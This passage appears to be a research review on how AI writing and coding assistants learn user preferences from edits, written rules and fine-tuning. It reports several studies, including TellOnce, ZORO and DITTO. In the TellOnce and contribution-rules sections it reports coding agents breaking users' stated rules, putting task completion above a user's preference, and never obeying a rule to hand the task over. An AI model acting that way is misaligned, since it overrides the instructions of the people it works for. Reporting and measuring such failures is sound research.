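Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* They had 30 beginners produce audio descriptions, which narrate videos for blind and low-vision audiences. Each person edited both better and worse AI drafts. Participants deleted an average of 11.3 passages per session from the worse drafts and 1.1 from the better ones.

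In the worse drafts, 83% of deletions removed something that a nearby description already covered. An assistant could have inferred from these deletions that people like brief descriptions, when the drafts were just repetitive. The drafts' wording also influenced how participants phrased their revisions, and participants left some subtle mistakes uncorrected.

An edit is therefore better evidence of what the user wants than no edit. If the user deletes a greeting, something about it was wrong for that email, but a formal sentence that the user keeps may be ideal or just acceptable. CIPHER treats the kept sentence as approved either way, so a style that the user only tolerates can become more common in its history.

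### Are edits still worth learning from?

The main argument for learning from edits is that users make them often and without extra effort. Writing samples produced specially for the assistant, like the unaided texts in PLUME, take effort that people use an assistant to avoid. In the study by Do and colleagues, describing a two-minute video took about 38 minutes from scratch, 31 with a worse draft and 14 with a better one. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, 58 of 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft for this kind of writing in future, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the model's text unchanged.

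Collecting more edits also helps average out random variation. If a user cuts a paragraph once because a meeting is about to start, edits to later emails will probably outweigh that one. But more edits don't remove a bias that affects all of them. If every draft has the same formal tone and the user always tolerates it, 100 edits will contain no more evidence that the user dislikes the tone than one edit would.

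Emails that the user sent before using the assistant avoid both problems, since they already exist and no draft influenced them. But they may not cover new situations, and they gradually become outdated. If the user wrote most of their newer emails by editing drafts, those can't simply replace the old ones.

An assistant could also vary its drafts, for example by including a greeting in some and leaving it out of others. If the user deletes the greeting from one draft and adds it to another, those edits help show when they want one, while a user who accepts both versions probably doesn't mind. This would make edits more informative, but the user would have to correct more drafts because some would deliberately differ from the assistant's best guess.

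Edits are a good way to find out that a rule is wrong, but a user's unaided writing is better for learning habits they wouldn't bother to restore when editing a draft.

### Which explanations could more edits rule out?

In the running example, the user deleted the greeting and the last paragraph from an email to a colleague. Later edits could count against each of the five explanations:

| Explanation | Later edit that would count against it |
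|---|---|
| The user dislikes greetings | The user adds a greeting to an email to a client |
| The user wants shorter emails | The user adds detail to several short drafts |
| The user is informal with this colleague | The user adds a greeting to a new email to the same colleague |
| The last paragraph was wrong | The user keeps deleting closing paragraphs that contain no mistakes |
| The email continued an exchange from that morning | The user also deletes the greeting when starting a new exchange |

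The explanations for the missing greeting are fairly easy to tell apart if the assistant writes to different people and records the recipient and time of each email. The assistant also has to leave the greeting out sometimes, because a user can't add a greeting that is already there.

It is harder to tell why the user deleted the last paragraph. If the user keeps the closing paragraph in the next five emails, the first one more likely contained a mistake, though the user may only be tolerating the others. If the user deletes those too, the assistant needs to know whether they were accurate to work out why, and it already believed they were when it wrote them. A short comment from the user would settle this faster than more edits.

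## Do assistants follow the rules they have learned?

An assistant may correctly learn to leave out the greeting when the user writes to a particular colleague, but still include one in the next draft. Either the software didn't put the rule in the prompt, or the model wrote a greeting despite the rule.

Li and colleagues found an example of the first failure when they tested four memory systems. All four had stored a user's objection to something the assistant did, but only the one that kept its memory in files showed the objection to the model before its next decision.

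In one test in *Leto* (2026), the prompt contained the full history of a conversation, including a preference the user had stated. The model followed the preference in only 3.3% of cases. The paper's memory system, also called Leto, instead puts a short profile of the user in every prompt. With Leto, the model followed a detected preference in 64% of cases, compared with 32% to 56% with other memory systems.

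In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), participants who worked with an assistant over several sessions said that the preferences it had learned helped, but less than restating those preferences in the current session.

### The gap between access and compliance

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents obey a preference after a user has corrected them. They started with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases where the user had corrected the agent.

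The researchers turned 19 of these cases into new tasks and removed the preference from each request. They wrote 29 checks for the results, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. The other 123 cases supplied the memories and rules. Six models then did the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
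| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a defined scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Even with all the rules in the prompt, the agents failed 45% of the checks. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list was probably not the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Others treated the user's preference as less important than finishing the task.

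The last condition raised compliance by 16 points, but it added both a precise scope and a check, so this test can't show how much each contributed. The percentages also depend on one user's preferences, and the researchers chose corrections that the user had to repeat. Agents might do better on preferences that need fewer corrections.

### From a correction to a check

The TellOnce system turns a correction into a rule and, where possible, a check that the software can run in later tasks. It doesn't change the model's weights. One correction in the study, slightly paraphrased, was "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." TellOnce would process it like this (some details are invented):

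1. **Detect the correction.** A model reads the user's message and decides whether it might contain a lasting preference. A request such as "refactor this file" doesn't, so TellOnce would store nothing. "Again" suggests that this one does.
2. **Interpret it.** The model reads the recent conversation to find out what "them" refers to. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user's message.
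3. **Set the scope and exceptions.** The rule becomes "before finishing, remove temporary files created during the task". It applies to any task that might create files. If the user had said "clean them up this time", TellOnce would not have stored a rule.
4. **Reconcile it with existing rules.** TellOnce can keep, revise or replace an existing rule, or add a new one. If there is already a rule about deleting log files, it might extend that rule. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
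5. **Build a check.** The check specifies when the rule applies, what evidence it needs and what counts as a violation. Ordinary code can check a few simple rules, such as a word limit. For this rule, a language model would have to compare the files in the workspace with a record of what the agent created.
6. **Validate the check.** A model writes between three and nine test cases. In one, the agent leaves a log file behind; in another, it deletes the file; in a third, it creates no files, so the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gives the right result every time.
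7. **Apply it later.** At the start of each turn, TellOnce selects the relevant rules and puts them in the prompt. It can run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file and before the user sees the answer. If the agent has left a log file behind, TellOnce asks it to fix this, with a limit of three such requests per turn.

A check can also return "unknown". If TellOnce has no record of which files existed before the task, it can't determine whether the agent created the log file, and it doesn't count the missing evidence as compliance.

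Zhou and colleagues also tested TellOnce's individual steps. Given 192 instructions, it stored none of the 48 that applied to only one task. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become rules, and two models used as judges both rated 105 as preserving the original meaning.

Building checks was harder. Of 31 correctly written rules, 19 couldn't be checked from the available evidence, and TellOnce rightly declined to check them. Only eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases. If a user's rules are similar, most of them will remain ordinary text in the prompt. In the email example, software can easily check for a greeting, but a rule such as "sound like me" would be hard to check.

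### How many violations remain?

The main experiment tested whether TellOnce could learn from corrections and apply the lessons to new tasks. It used two benchmarks: ClawArena, in which an agent answers a series of questions using files that change over time, and travel planning from MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with different hidden preferences, corrected the agents during the learning tasks.

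The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks were 474 questions from ClawArena and 415 about travel for each user. An answer counted as a violation if it broke at least one preference that applied. The strongest competing system was PGMem, which stores information about the user as a graph.

| Model and benchmark | Violations: no memory | Violations: PGMem | Violations: TellOnce | Task score: no memory | Task score: TellOnce |
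|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 53.7 | 53.4 |

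TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, but about two in five answers still broke a preference with GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, as did more than two in three with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Task scores hardly changed. They were lower than with no memory in five of the six rows, but by at most 1.6 points, and results often varied by that much between users.

A further comparison shows where the improvement came from. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, TellOnce had 42.3 points fewer violations than PGMem:

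- Putting all of TellOnce's rules in the prompt as ordinary text lowered violations from 81.5% to 58.7%, a gain of 22.8 points.
- Selecting only the relevant rules lowered them to 55.5%, another 3.2 points.
- Checking the work and requesting corrections lowered them to 39.2%, another 16.3 points.

More than half of the gain therefore came from the written rules alone. On the travel tasks, the rules accounted for nearly all of it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, selected rules without checks left 14.3% of answers in violation, and adding checks reduced this only to 13.6%.

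The scoring may favour TellOnce. GPT-6 Luna ran TellOnce's checks and also scored the final answers, so TellOnce could have an answer revised until it passed that model's checks. Compared with corrections from five real people, the simulated users were good at choosing when to object, but their feedback identified the right preference only 67% of the time.

### Requiring proof that the agent followed a rule

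*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a coding agent to show that it followed rules developers had already written. It first attaches each rule to the step of the agent's plan where the rule matters. For a rule marked as strict, the agent must submit evidence, such as the relevant code, before it can move on. Without it, a command rejects the attempt and lists the rules that still need evidence. Developers can also require the agent to run a test.

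The researchers compared four versions on nine programming tasks, using the coding agent Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers graded the 36 sessions.

| Version | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a file | 51% | 64% |
| Rules in a file, and the agent marks each step complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to steps of the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Rules attached, with proof required | 80% | 77% |

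Attaching rules to the plan improved compliance by about 12 or 13 points, and so did requiring proof. The differences in completed features were not statistically significant. The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding with an agent.

ZORO helped most with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before it deletes something. Compliance with these rules rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. An agent can often pick up a coding convention from the surrounding files, but finished code doesn't show whether the agent asked permission first. Similarly, an email assistant could learn "no greeting" from past emails but not "check with me before you promise a date".

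Ma and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came from the rules themselves. An agent could follow a rule's wording and still not do what the user meant. In a separate study with 12 experienced users, one participant had a rule against showing personally identifiable information. The agent left out a customer ID she wanted to keep, so she added a list of what counted as personal information.

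Participants refined 13 rules after their first task because the agent had applied them incorrectly. In the second task, the agent applied 12 of them correctly. The study had no comparison group whose rules stayed the same, so the agent might have applied some of the 12 correctly even without the refinements.

The TellOnce experiment also tested ZORO, whose violation rates were within five points of those of a system with no memory. In ZORO's own evaluation, researchers had written the rules in advance, while in the TellOnce experiment it had to learn them from corrections. This may explain part of the difference, since requiring proof doesn't help much if the system hasn't learned the right rule.

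### Rules collected from code reviews

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) describe a team at Microsoft that turned code review comments into rules for its coding agents. When a reviewer pointed out a mistake that could happen again, an engineer added a rule to a shared file. The agents loaded this file at the start of each session and went through a checklist before submitting their work.

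Over four weeks, the list grew from 5 general rules to 18, alongside at least 15 coding standards. The team tracked nine kinds of mistake and, after adding a rule, saw none of them again in 74 exposures, by the paper's count.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The team counted every later session as an exposure, even if the agent had no chance to make the mistake. They recorded only 11 sessions, four of which mainly involved writing code. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how often the agents would have repeated these mistakes without the rules.

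Two rules conflicted during the deployment. One required agents to close every resource of a certain type when they finished with it. A later rule prohibited them from closing a particular kind of network connection, because other software managed it. Both rules covered these connections, so the team narrowed the scope of the first.

The conflicting chatbot rules that Petridis and colleagues saw had a similar cause, but here the engineers could look up which behaviour was correct. If a user's rules include both "keep emails short" and "keep all the details", only the user can decide which matters more. TellOnce checks for conflicts when it adds a rule, while ZORO has no method for resolving them.

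### Which rules do agents ignore?

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents had made to them. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance was sharply split between instructions they followed consistently and others they almost never followed. An average compliance rate can therefore mislead a user who cares about one particular rule.

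Rules that tell an agent to hold back seem especially hard for agents to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict how people may use AI. Some projects required agents to disclose that AI had written the code, while others required them to refuse the task or hand it over. In the basic test, the agents opened the rules file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the disclosure rule in the prompt raised compliance to 76% or 77% for two of the agents. But none obeyed the rule to hand the task over, even when the prompt included it.

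The wording of a rule also affects compliance. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. It required the agent to put a short comment in every function it added or changed. The researchers worded the rule four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
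|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment to every function you change") | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional ("If you change a function, add the comment") | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition ("Never change a function without the comment") | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct version, even though both required the same thing. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent can overlook a condition because it first has to judge whether the condition applies. The researchers used only one sentence for each style, so some of the difference may come from the exact wording.

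This is a problem for learned preferences because many are accurate only with a condition. "If the email is to this colleague, leave out the greeting" has the right scope, but a model may follow it less reliably than "leave out the greeting". One solution is for the software to check the recipient and give the model only the direct instruction. TellOnce partly does this by selecting rules first, but it still includes their conditions in the prompt.

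### What happens as rules accumulate?

A list of learned rules tends to grow. In the TellOnce study, two months of coding transcripts produced a library of 47 entries for one user.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set the essay's length, number of paragraphs, first word, last sentence and punctuation. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay met every rule.

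| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all 40 rules in only 23.8% of essays. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra rule is another chance to fail. But if the model had remained as reliable on each rule as it was with 10, and its mistakes were independent, it would have obeyed all 40 in about 77% of essays (0.938⁴). It may have lost track of individual rules, or the rules may have made one another harder to follow, since fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is difficult.

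Earlier results were less severe. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions grew, older models followed each one at a fairly steady rate but followed all of them together less often. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite a study in which neither the length of an instruction file nor conflicting instructions changed how often coding agents complied.

Every rule in Eliav's test applied to every essay, whereas most of a user's rules are irrelevant to any one email. A system can therefore keep hundreds of rules and select only a few to give the model. But selection becomes less accurate as the number of rules grows. With 47 rules, TellOnce found 93.3% of the relevant ones, and 84.8% of those it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. If the selector misses a rule, the model doesn't receive it and TellOnce doesn't check the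 output against it.

Assistants can also become less compliant as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a test in which models had to keep following instructions for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites similar evidence that coding agents follow rules less as they write more code in one session. In a long conversation, users may therefore need to check that the assistant still follows their rules, or at least remind it of them.

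### Following a rule where it doesn't belong

An assistant can also follow a rule too readily. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested whether assistants with memory brought up irrelevant facts, repeated themselves or agreed with users too easily. They scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than the same models without memory. Systems that summarised the user or recorded relationships between events tended to do worse than simple retrieval. With GPT-4o mini, scores fell by 32.7% with simple retrieval and by 51.3% with MemU, one of the more elaborate systems. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a neat profile of the user can lead an assistant to use it everywhere.

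Lu and colleagues' test with paired situations showed that more recent models have the same problem. The models were much better at recognising a suitable answer than at writing one. Claude Opus 5 was right in both situations in 66.4% of pairs when it chose from four replies, but in only 9.3% when it wrote its own. In the coffee example, it correctly chose the self-serve coffee when that was one of the four replies.

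A stricter instruction to consider whether a preference applied helped somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable replies in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. Filtering memories by topic would not have helped, because a relevance test marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. For example, a preference about coffee is relevant to any request for coffee, even when the user can't afford the preferred kind.

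Since models recognise suitable answers better than they write them, a separate step could check whether each rule fits the situation before the assistant uses it. In TellOnce's version of this step, checks can return "not applicable", and the user's current request takes priority over any stored rule. But its violation rate counts only cases where the agent broke a preference that applied, so an agent could score well while also following rules where they don't apply.

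Checks can make this mistake worse. Suppose TellOnce has stored "leave out the greeting" without limiting it to the colleague, but the model sensibly includes a greeting to a new client. The check would flag the greeting as a violation and prompt the model to remove it.

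## What does fine-tuning on a user's edits offer instead?

An assistant that uses written rules can infer the wrong rule from an edit or ignore the right one. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on the edits, without writing any rules. No model then has to choose among the five explanations for the deleted greeting and paragraph, but nobody can read the weights to find out which explanation they reflect.

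### Three signals in one edit

A developer can use the edit to the colleague's email for training in three ways:

- As a target: the model learns to write the edited email when it receives the same request.
- As a comparison: the model learns to make the edited email more likely relative to the draft.
- As a cost: the draft took 43 tokens of editing, and the model learns to write drafts with a low cost.

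Using the edited email as a training target treats every sentence left in it as ideal, including any that the user merely tolerated. Training on a comparison between the draft and the edited email assumes only that the edit improved the email. Penalizing the model for the amount of editing scores the draft as a whole, so it doesn't show which part was wrong.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, a paper from the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues analyse all three signals.

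### The three objectives

A policy, π, is a model described by the probability π(*y* | *x*) that it writes the text *y* in the context *x*. The training data contain *n* edits. Edit *i* has a context *x*ᵢ, a draft *y*ᵢ and an edited text *y*′ᵢ. The original model, which wrote the drafts, is π_ref.

Supervised fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log π(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

This is the average log-probability of the edited texts. The drafts don't appear in it.

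Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both texts. It maximises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log σ( β log [π(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_ref(*y*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] − β log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_ref(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] )

Each fraction compares how likely the new and original models are to write a text. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so σ receives 0 and returns 0.5. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the edited email while halving that of the draft, σ receives log 2, about 0.69, and returns 0.67.

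Reinforcement learning takes two steps. The developer first trains a cost model *f* to predict the edit distance *c*ᵢ from the context and draft, by minimising

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *c*ᵢ)²

The second step looks for the policy that minimises the average, over the recorded contexts and the texts *y* that the policy would write, of

*f̄*(*x*ᵢ, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*ᵢ) / π_ref(*y* | *x*ᵢ)]

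Here *f̄* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost. Many cost models may fit the recorded edits about equally well, and *f̄* takes the highest prediction among them. This keeps the policy away from unusual texts whose cost a single model might underestimate. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. Calculating *f̄* is usually impractical, so Misra and colleagues analysed this objective but did not test it.

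### An assumption about how people edit

The analysis of the first two signals depends on an assumption that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π⋆(*y*′ | *x*) / π⋆(*y* | *x*)

On the left, *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user who receives the draft *y* changes it to *y*′. On the right, π⋆ is the ideal policy, which minimizes the expected editing cost plus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

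People edit worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, by the same ratio as the ideal policy's probability of writing the better text to its probability of writing the worse one. If the ideal policy would write the colleague's email without a greeting four times as often as with one, the user is four times as likely to delete a greeting as to add one.

Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any given draft into the best possible text in a single edit. They prove that editing shrinks the distance between the model's distribution of texts and the ideal one to at most 1 − γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.3, a distance of 0.8 falls to 0.56 or less.

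Real users may not meet this second condition, because someone who stops editing once a draft is acceptable may never reach the best text. In that case γ is close to 0, and the guarantee that editing brings the text closer to the ideal is very weak.

### When each signal works best

Misra and colleagues calculate how many edits each of the three methods needs to come within a chosen error, ε, of the ideal policy. The number grows with 1/ε² for each method, so halving the error takes about four times as many edits.

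Supervised fine-tuning has a further error that more data can't remove. In one form of the bound, this error is proportional to

(1 − γ) × *D*(π_ref, π⋆)

where *D* is the average distance between the original model and the ideal policy. The model imitates the edited texts, so if users improve drafts only partly, it learns to write partly improved drafts. The method works best when users edit thoroughly or the original model is already close to what they want.

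DPO avoids that limit because it only requires knowing which version of each text is better. But it needs more data if the recorded texts cover too little of what the trained model might write. For example, if every recorded draft is formal, the comparisons provide little evidence of how the user would judge a chatty one.

Learning from the editing cost doesn't rely on the balance equation. It works best when that cost is easy to predict and the original model has a reasonable chance of writing what the user wants.

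### Choosing a model as edits arrive

A developer can't know in advance how thoroughly a user will edit, so Misra and colleagues train several models on the recorded edits and choose between them while the assistant is in use. They choose with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying each model against using the one that has done best so far.

The algorithm first tries each model once. In each later round *t*, it picks the model with the lowest value of

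*C*/*N* − α √(log *t* / *N*)

*C* is the total editing cost of that model's drafts and *N* is the number of times the algorithm has used the model, so *C*/*N* is the model's average editing cost. The second term favours models with few trials, and α sets how strongly it does so.

Suppose that by round 100 one model has written 80 drafts that needed an average of 50 tokens of edits, and another has written 20 that needed an average of 60. The researchers set α to 150, which gives scores of about 14 and −12. The algorithm picks the second model, despite its higher average, because there is less evidence about it. The models' weights don't change during this stage.

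### What the experiments found

The experiments used PRELUDE's two tasks, summaries and emails, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Qwen 3 32B as the simulated user. The training data consisted of 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two kinds of user. A strong user corrected each draft for every hidden preference that applied to it, while a weak user corrected it for only a random selection of them. All 200 test rounds used a strong user.

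The experiments compared the original model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a model trained on both objectives together, and the bandit algorithm choosing among the three trained models. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The first number in each cell is from tests with the Qwen user, and the second is from tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the user.

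| Method | Summaries, strong training user | Summaries, weak training user | Emails, strong training user | Emails, weak training user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| Supervised | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Both objectives | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
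| Bandit algorithm | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning worked less well when the training user corrected only some of the problems. On summaries, it nearly halved the amount of editing after training on the strong user's edits, but barely helped after training on the weak user's. DPO's results depended less on the kind of user, though on summaries it did worse than the original model after training on the strong user's edits.

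Training on both objectives cut editing by 78% in the best case but hardly helped on emails with the weak user's data. The bandit algorithm was not the best method in any column, but it was never far behind. Its worst shortfall against the best method averaged 0.159 with the Qwen user, compared with 0.161 for the model trained on both objectives, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

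The ranking changed little when Llama replaced Qwen as the test user. But Llama received the same list of hidden preferences, so this only tests a different editor with the same preferences. The experiments don't show what happens when the new user has different preferences, as a second person using the same email assistant probably would.

Some failures resembled CIPHER's. One model had learned the styles but applied them to the wrong kinds of document. It wrote a question-and-answer summary for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, then wrote ordinary prose for a document that needed questions and answers.

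The baselines did not include retrieved examples or a written-rule system, although Gao, who developed CIPHER, co-wrote this paper too. The results can't be compared with CIPHER's earlier scores, because the models, source documents and edit-distance measure were different.

### Learning from a few examples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, an earlier method that needed far less data. It fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten texts from one person, which can be writing samples or drafts the person has edited.

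DITTO first trains the model briefly on the user's texts, then has it write several new texts for each request those texts answered. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the user's text to all of the model's, and repeats the process with the improved model. DITTO also ranks texts from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions, which helps prevent overfitting. A handful of examples can therefore produce a large set of comparisons.

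In one study, 16 people edited GPT-4's email drafts, and DITTO learned from the edited versions. Its win rate was 12 percentage points higher than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 23.9 points higher than prompting with examples, and 27.9 points higher than prompting with instructions the participants wrote themselves. The last comparison suggests that handwritten instructions work less well than DITTO, though a system that infers rules from edits might produce better instructions.

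C3PO, another method from 2024, trained models on verbal feedback, such as "no greetings for her", while trying to stop them from applying it too broadly. Written rules can also be applied too broadly, but people can correct them by adding a condition to a sentence, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model.

The more recent *Small Is Enough* (2026) pairs texts a user wrote with AI versions of them, then trains an adapter to turn each AI version back into the original. The training objective counts only the user's words, so the adapter doesn't learn to produce the AI's style.

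### Editing one preference into the weights

If a preference is already known, a developer can try to change only the part of the model relevant to it. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapts techniques for correcting facts inside a model. It represents a preference as a subject and a desired answer, such as "restaurants" and "peanut-free", and changes the weights so that questions about the subject lead to that answer.

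A narrow edit may work only for the exact wording used to make it. Huang and colleagues found that ROME, one of the techniques they tested, worked on direct questions but failed on rephrased and indirect ones, so they added groups of synonyms for each subject and answer. Performance on indirect questions improved as the groups grew to about three terms, then levelled off.

Another test measured how well models retained preferences over ten turns of conversation on unrelated subjects. When a preference appeared only in the prompt at the start, fewer than 20% of answers showed awareness of it by the eighth turn. Models with edited weights continued to show awareness of the preference.

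This is an advantage over a rule that appears once and is buried in a long conversation. But the test didn't include a system that retrieves the preference when it's needed, as CIPHER and TellOnce do. It also didn't penalise models for using a preference in the wrong situation. And the method requires someone to supply the preference, so it replaces only the step of applying a written rule, not the step of inferring it.

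### Direct comparisons on the same person's data

Few studies give the same person's data to both a system that writes descriptions and one that fine-tunes. In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) did this with seven texts from each of 20 authors. The HyPerAlign system wrote up to ten hypotheses about an author's style and put them in a model's prompt. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each author with DITTO. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then judged which system's text was better.

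The result depended on what the judge was given. In the main test, the judge received the hypotheses and rated how well the texts fitted them, which favoured the system that had used them as instructions. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledged this problem and ran a second test in which the judge received the author's own texts instead. The table shows how often the hypotheses beat DITTO (the second-test figures are averages of the published results for each author).

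| Model prompted with hypotheses | Emails and blogs: judge saw hypotheses | Emails and blogs: judge saw author's texts | News: judge saw hypotheses | News: judge saw author's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 58% | 67% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 53% | 55% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 79% | 75% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 74% | 79% | 45% | 61% |

DITTO always used Mistral 7B, so the first row is the fairest comparison. With the author's texts as the standard, written hypotheses won slightly more often on emails and blogs but lost heavily on news. News articles contain less of the writer's personality, so a description may have less to capture. The larger models' results reflect both the hypotheses and the models' general ability, and even GPT-4 did little better than DITTO on emails and blogs.

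Cao and colleagues made a second comparison, using past records instead of edits. A private adapter for each user beat a written profile on five of the six tasks. Two of those, film tagging and headlines, appeared earlier. The table shows the others, along with results for a model trained on the task but given no information about the user.

| Task and measure | No user information | Written profile | Private adapter |
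|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying which paper an author cited (accuracy) | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.654 |
| Sorting news into categories (accuracy) | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.286 | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Writing paper titles (word overlap) | 0.512 | 0.491 | 0.502 |

The adapter's clearest gains were in predicting ratings and tagging films. It did no better than the model with no user information on either writing task, so these results give little reason to expect an adapter to write better emails.

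Combining text with an adapter also had mixed effects. Adding retrieved records and a written profile raised the adapter's accuracy on citations from 0.654 to 0.715, but lowered it on film tags from 0.679 to 0.521.

A developer can also turn a written profile into weights. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a network that takes the profile and relevant past records and produces an adapter in a single pass. In Cao and colleagues' tests, this did better on five of the six tasks than putting a profile and one past record in the prompt. The profile remains readable, and a user could in principle edit it and get a new adapter without more training, but the adapter might not reflect every change to the text.

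None of these studies infers rules from a set of edits and also fine-tunes a model on the same edits, so the available evidence doesn't show which approach learns more from a user's corrections.

### Do the usual objections to fine-tuning hold?

Compact methods have weakened the argument that a separate adapter for each user takes too much storage. Sui and colleagues found that these methods work partly because different users' adapters have much in common. They took 32 directions of change, less than 1% of those possible, from one group of users' adapters. Those directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

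Training time varies just as much. In *Premier* (2026), which personalises image generation, training an adapter took 1.2 hours per user. Huang and colleagues' weight edits took between 0.2 and 13.6 seconds each on average, depending on the technique. Either way, a developer needs access to the weights and suitable hardware.

Most individuals could not produce data sets as large as those in Misra and colleagues' experiments. Someone who edits ten emails a day would take almost three years to produce 10,000 edits. A service could combine many people's edits, but it would then learn mainly what those people have in common. DITTO shows that a few texts can be enough to learn a single user's style. Sui and colleagues' method also works with short histories, because it learns most of what it needs from other users.

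Updating a model as new evidence arrives can still take a lot of data. When Cao and colleagues updated only a user's own vectors, the model improved steadily at writing paper titles, where users had long histories. It improved less at tagging films, where each update contained only a few examples. A written rule can change after a single correction, but the new rule may be wrong.

**Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities.** Misra and colleagues found that DPO and the combined objective often produced models that repeated text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before scoring, so the published edit distances understate the damage. In *Premier*, a personalised image model drew two aeroplanes when prompted for three.

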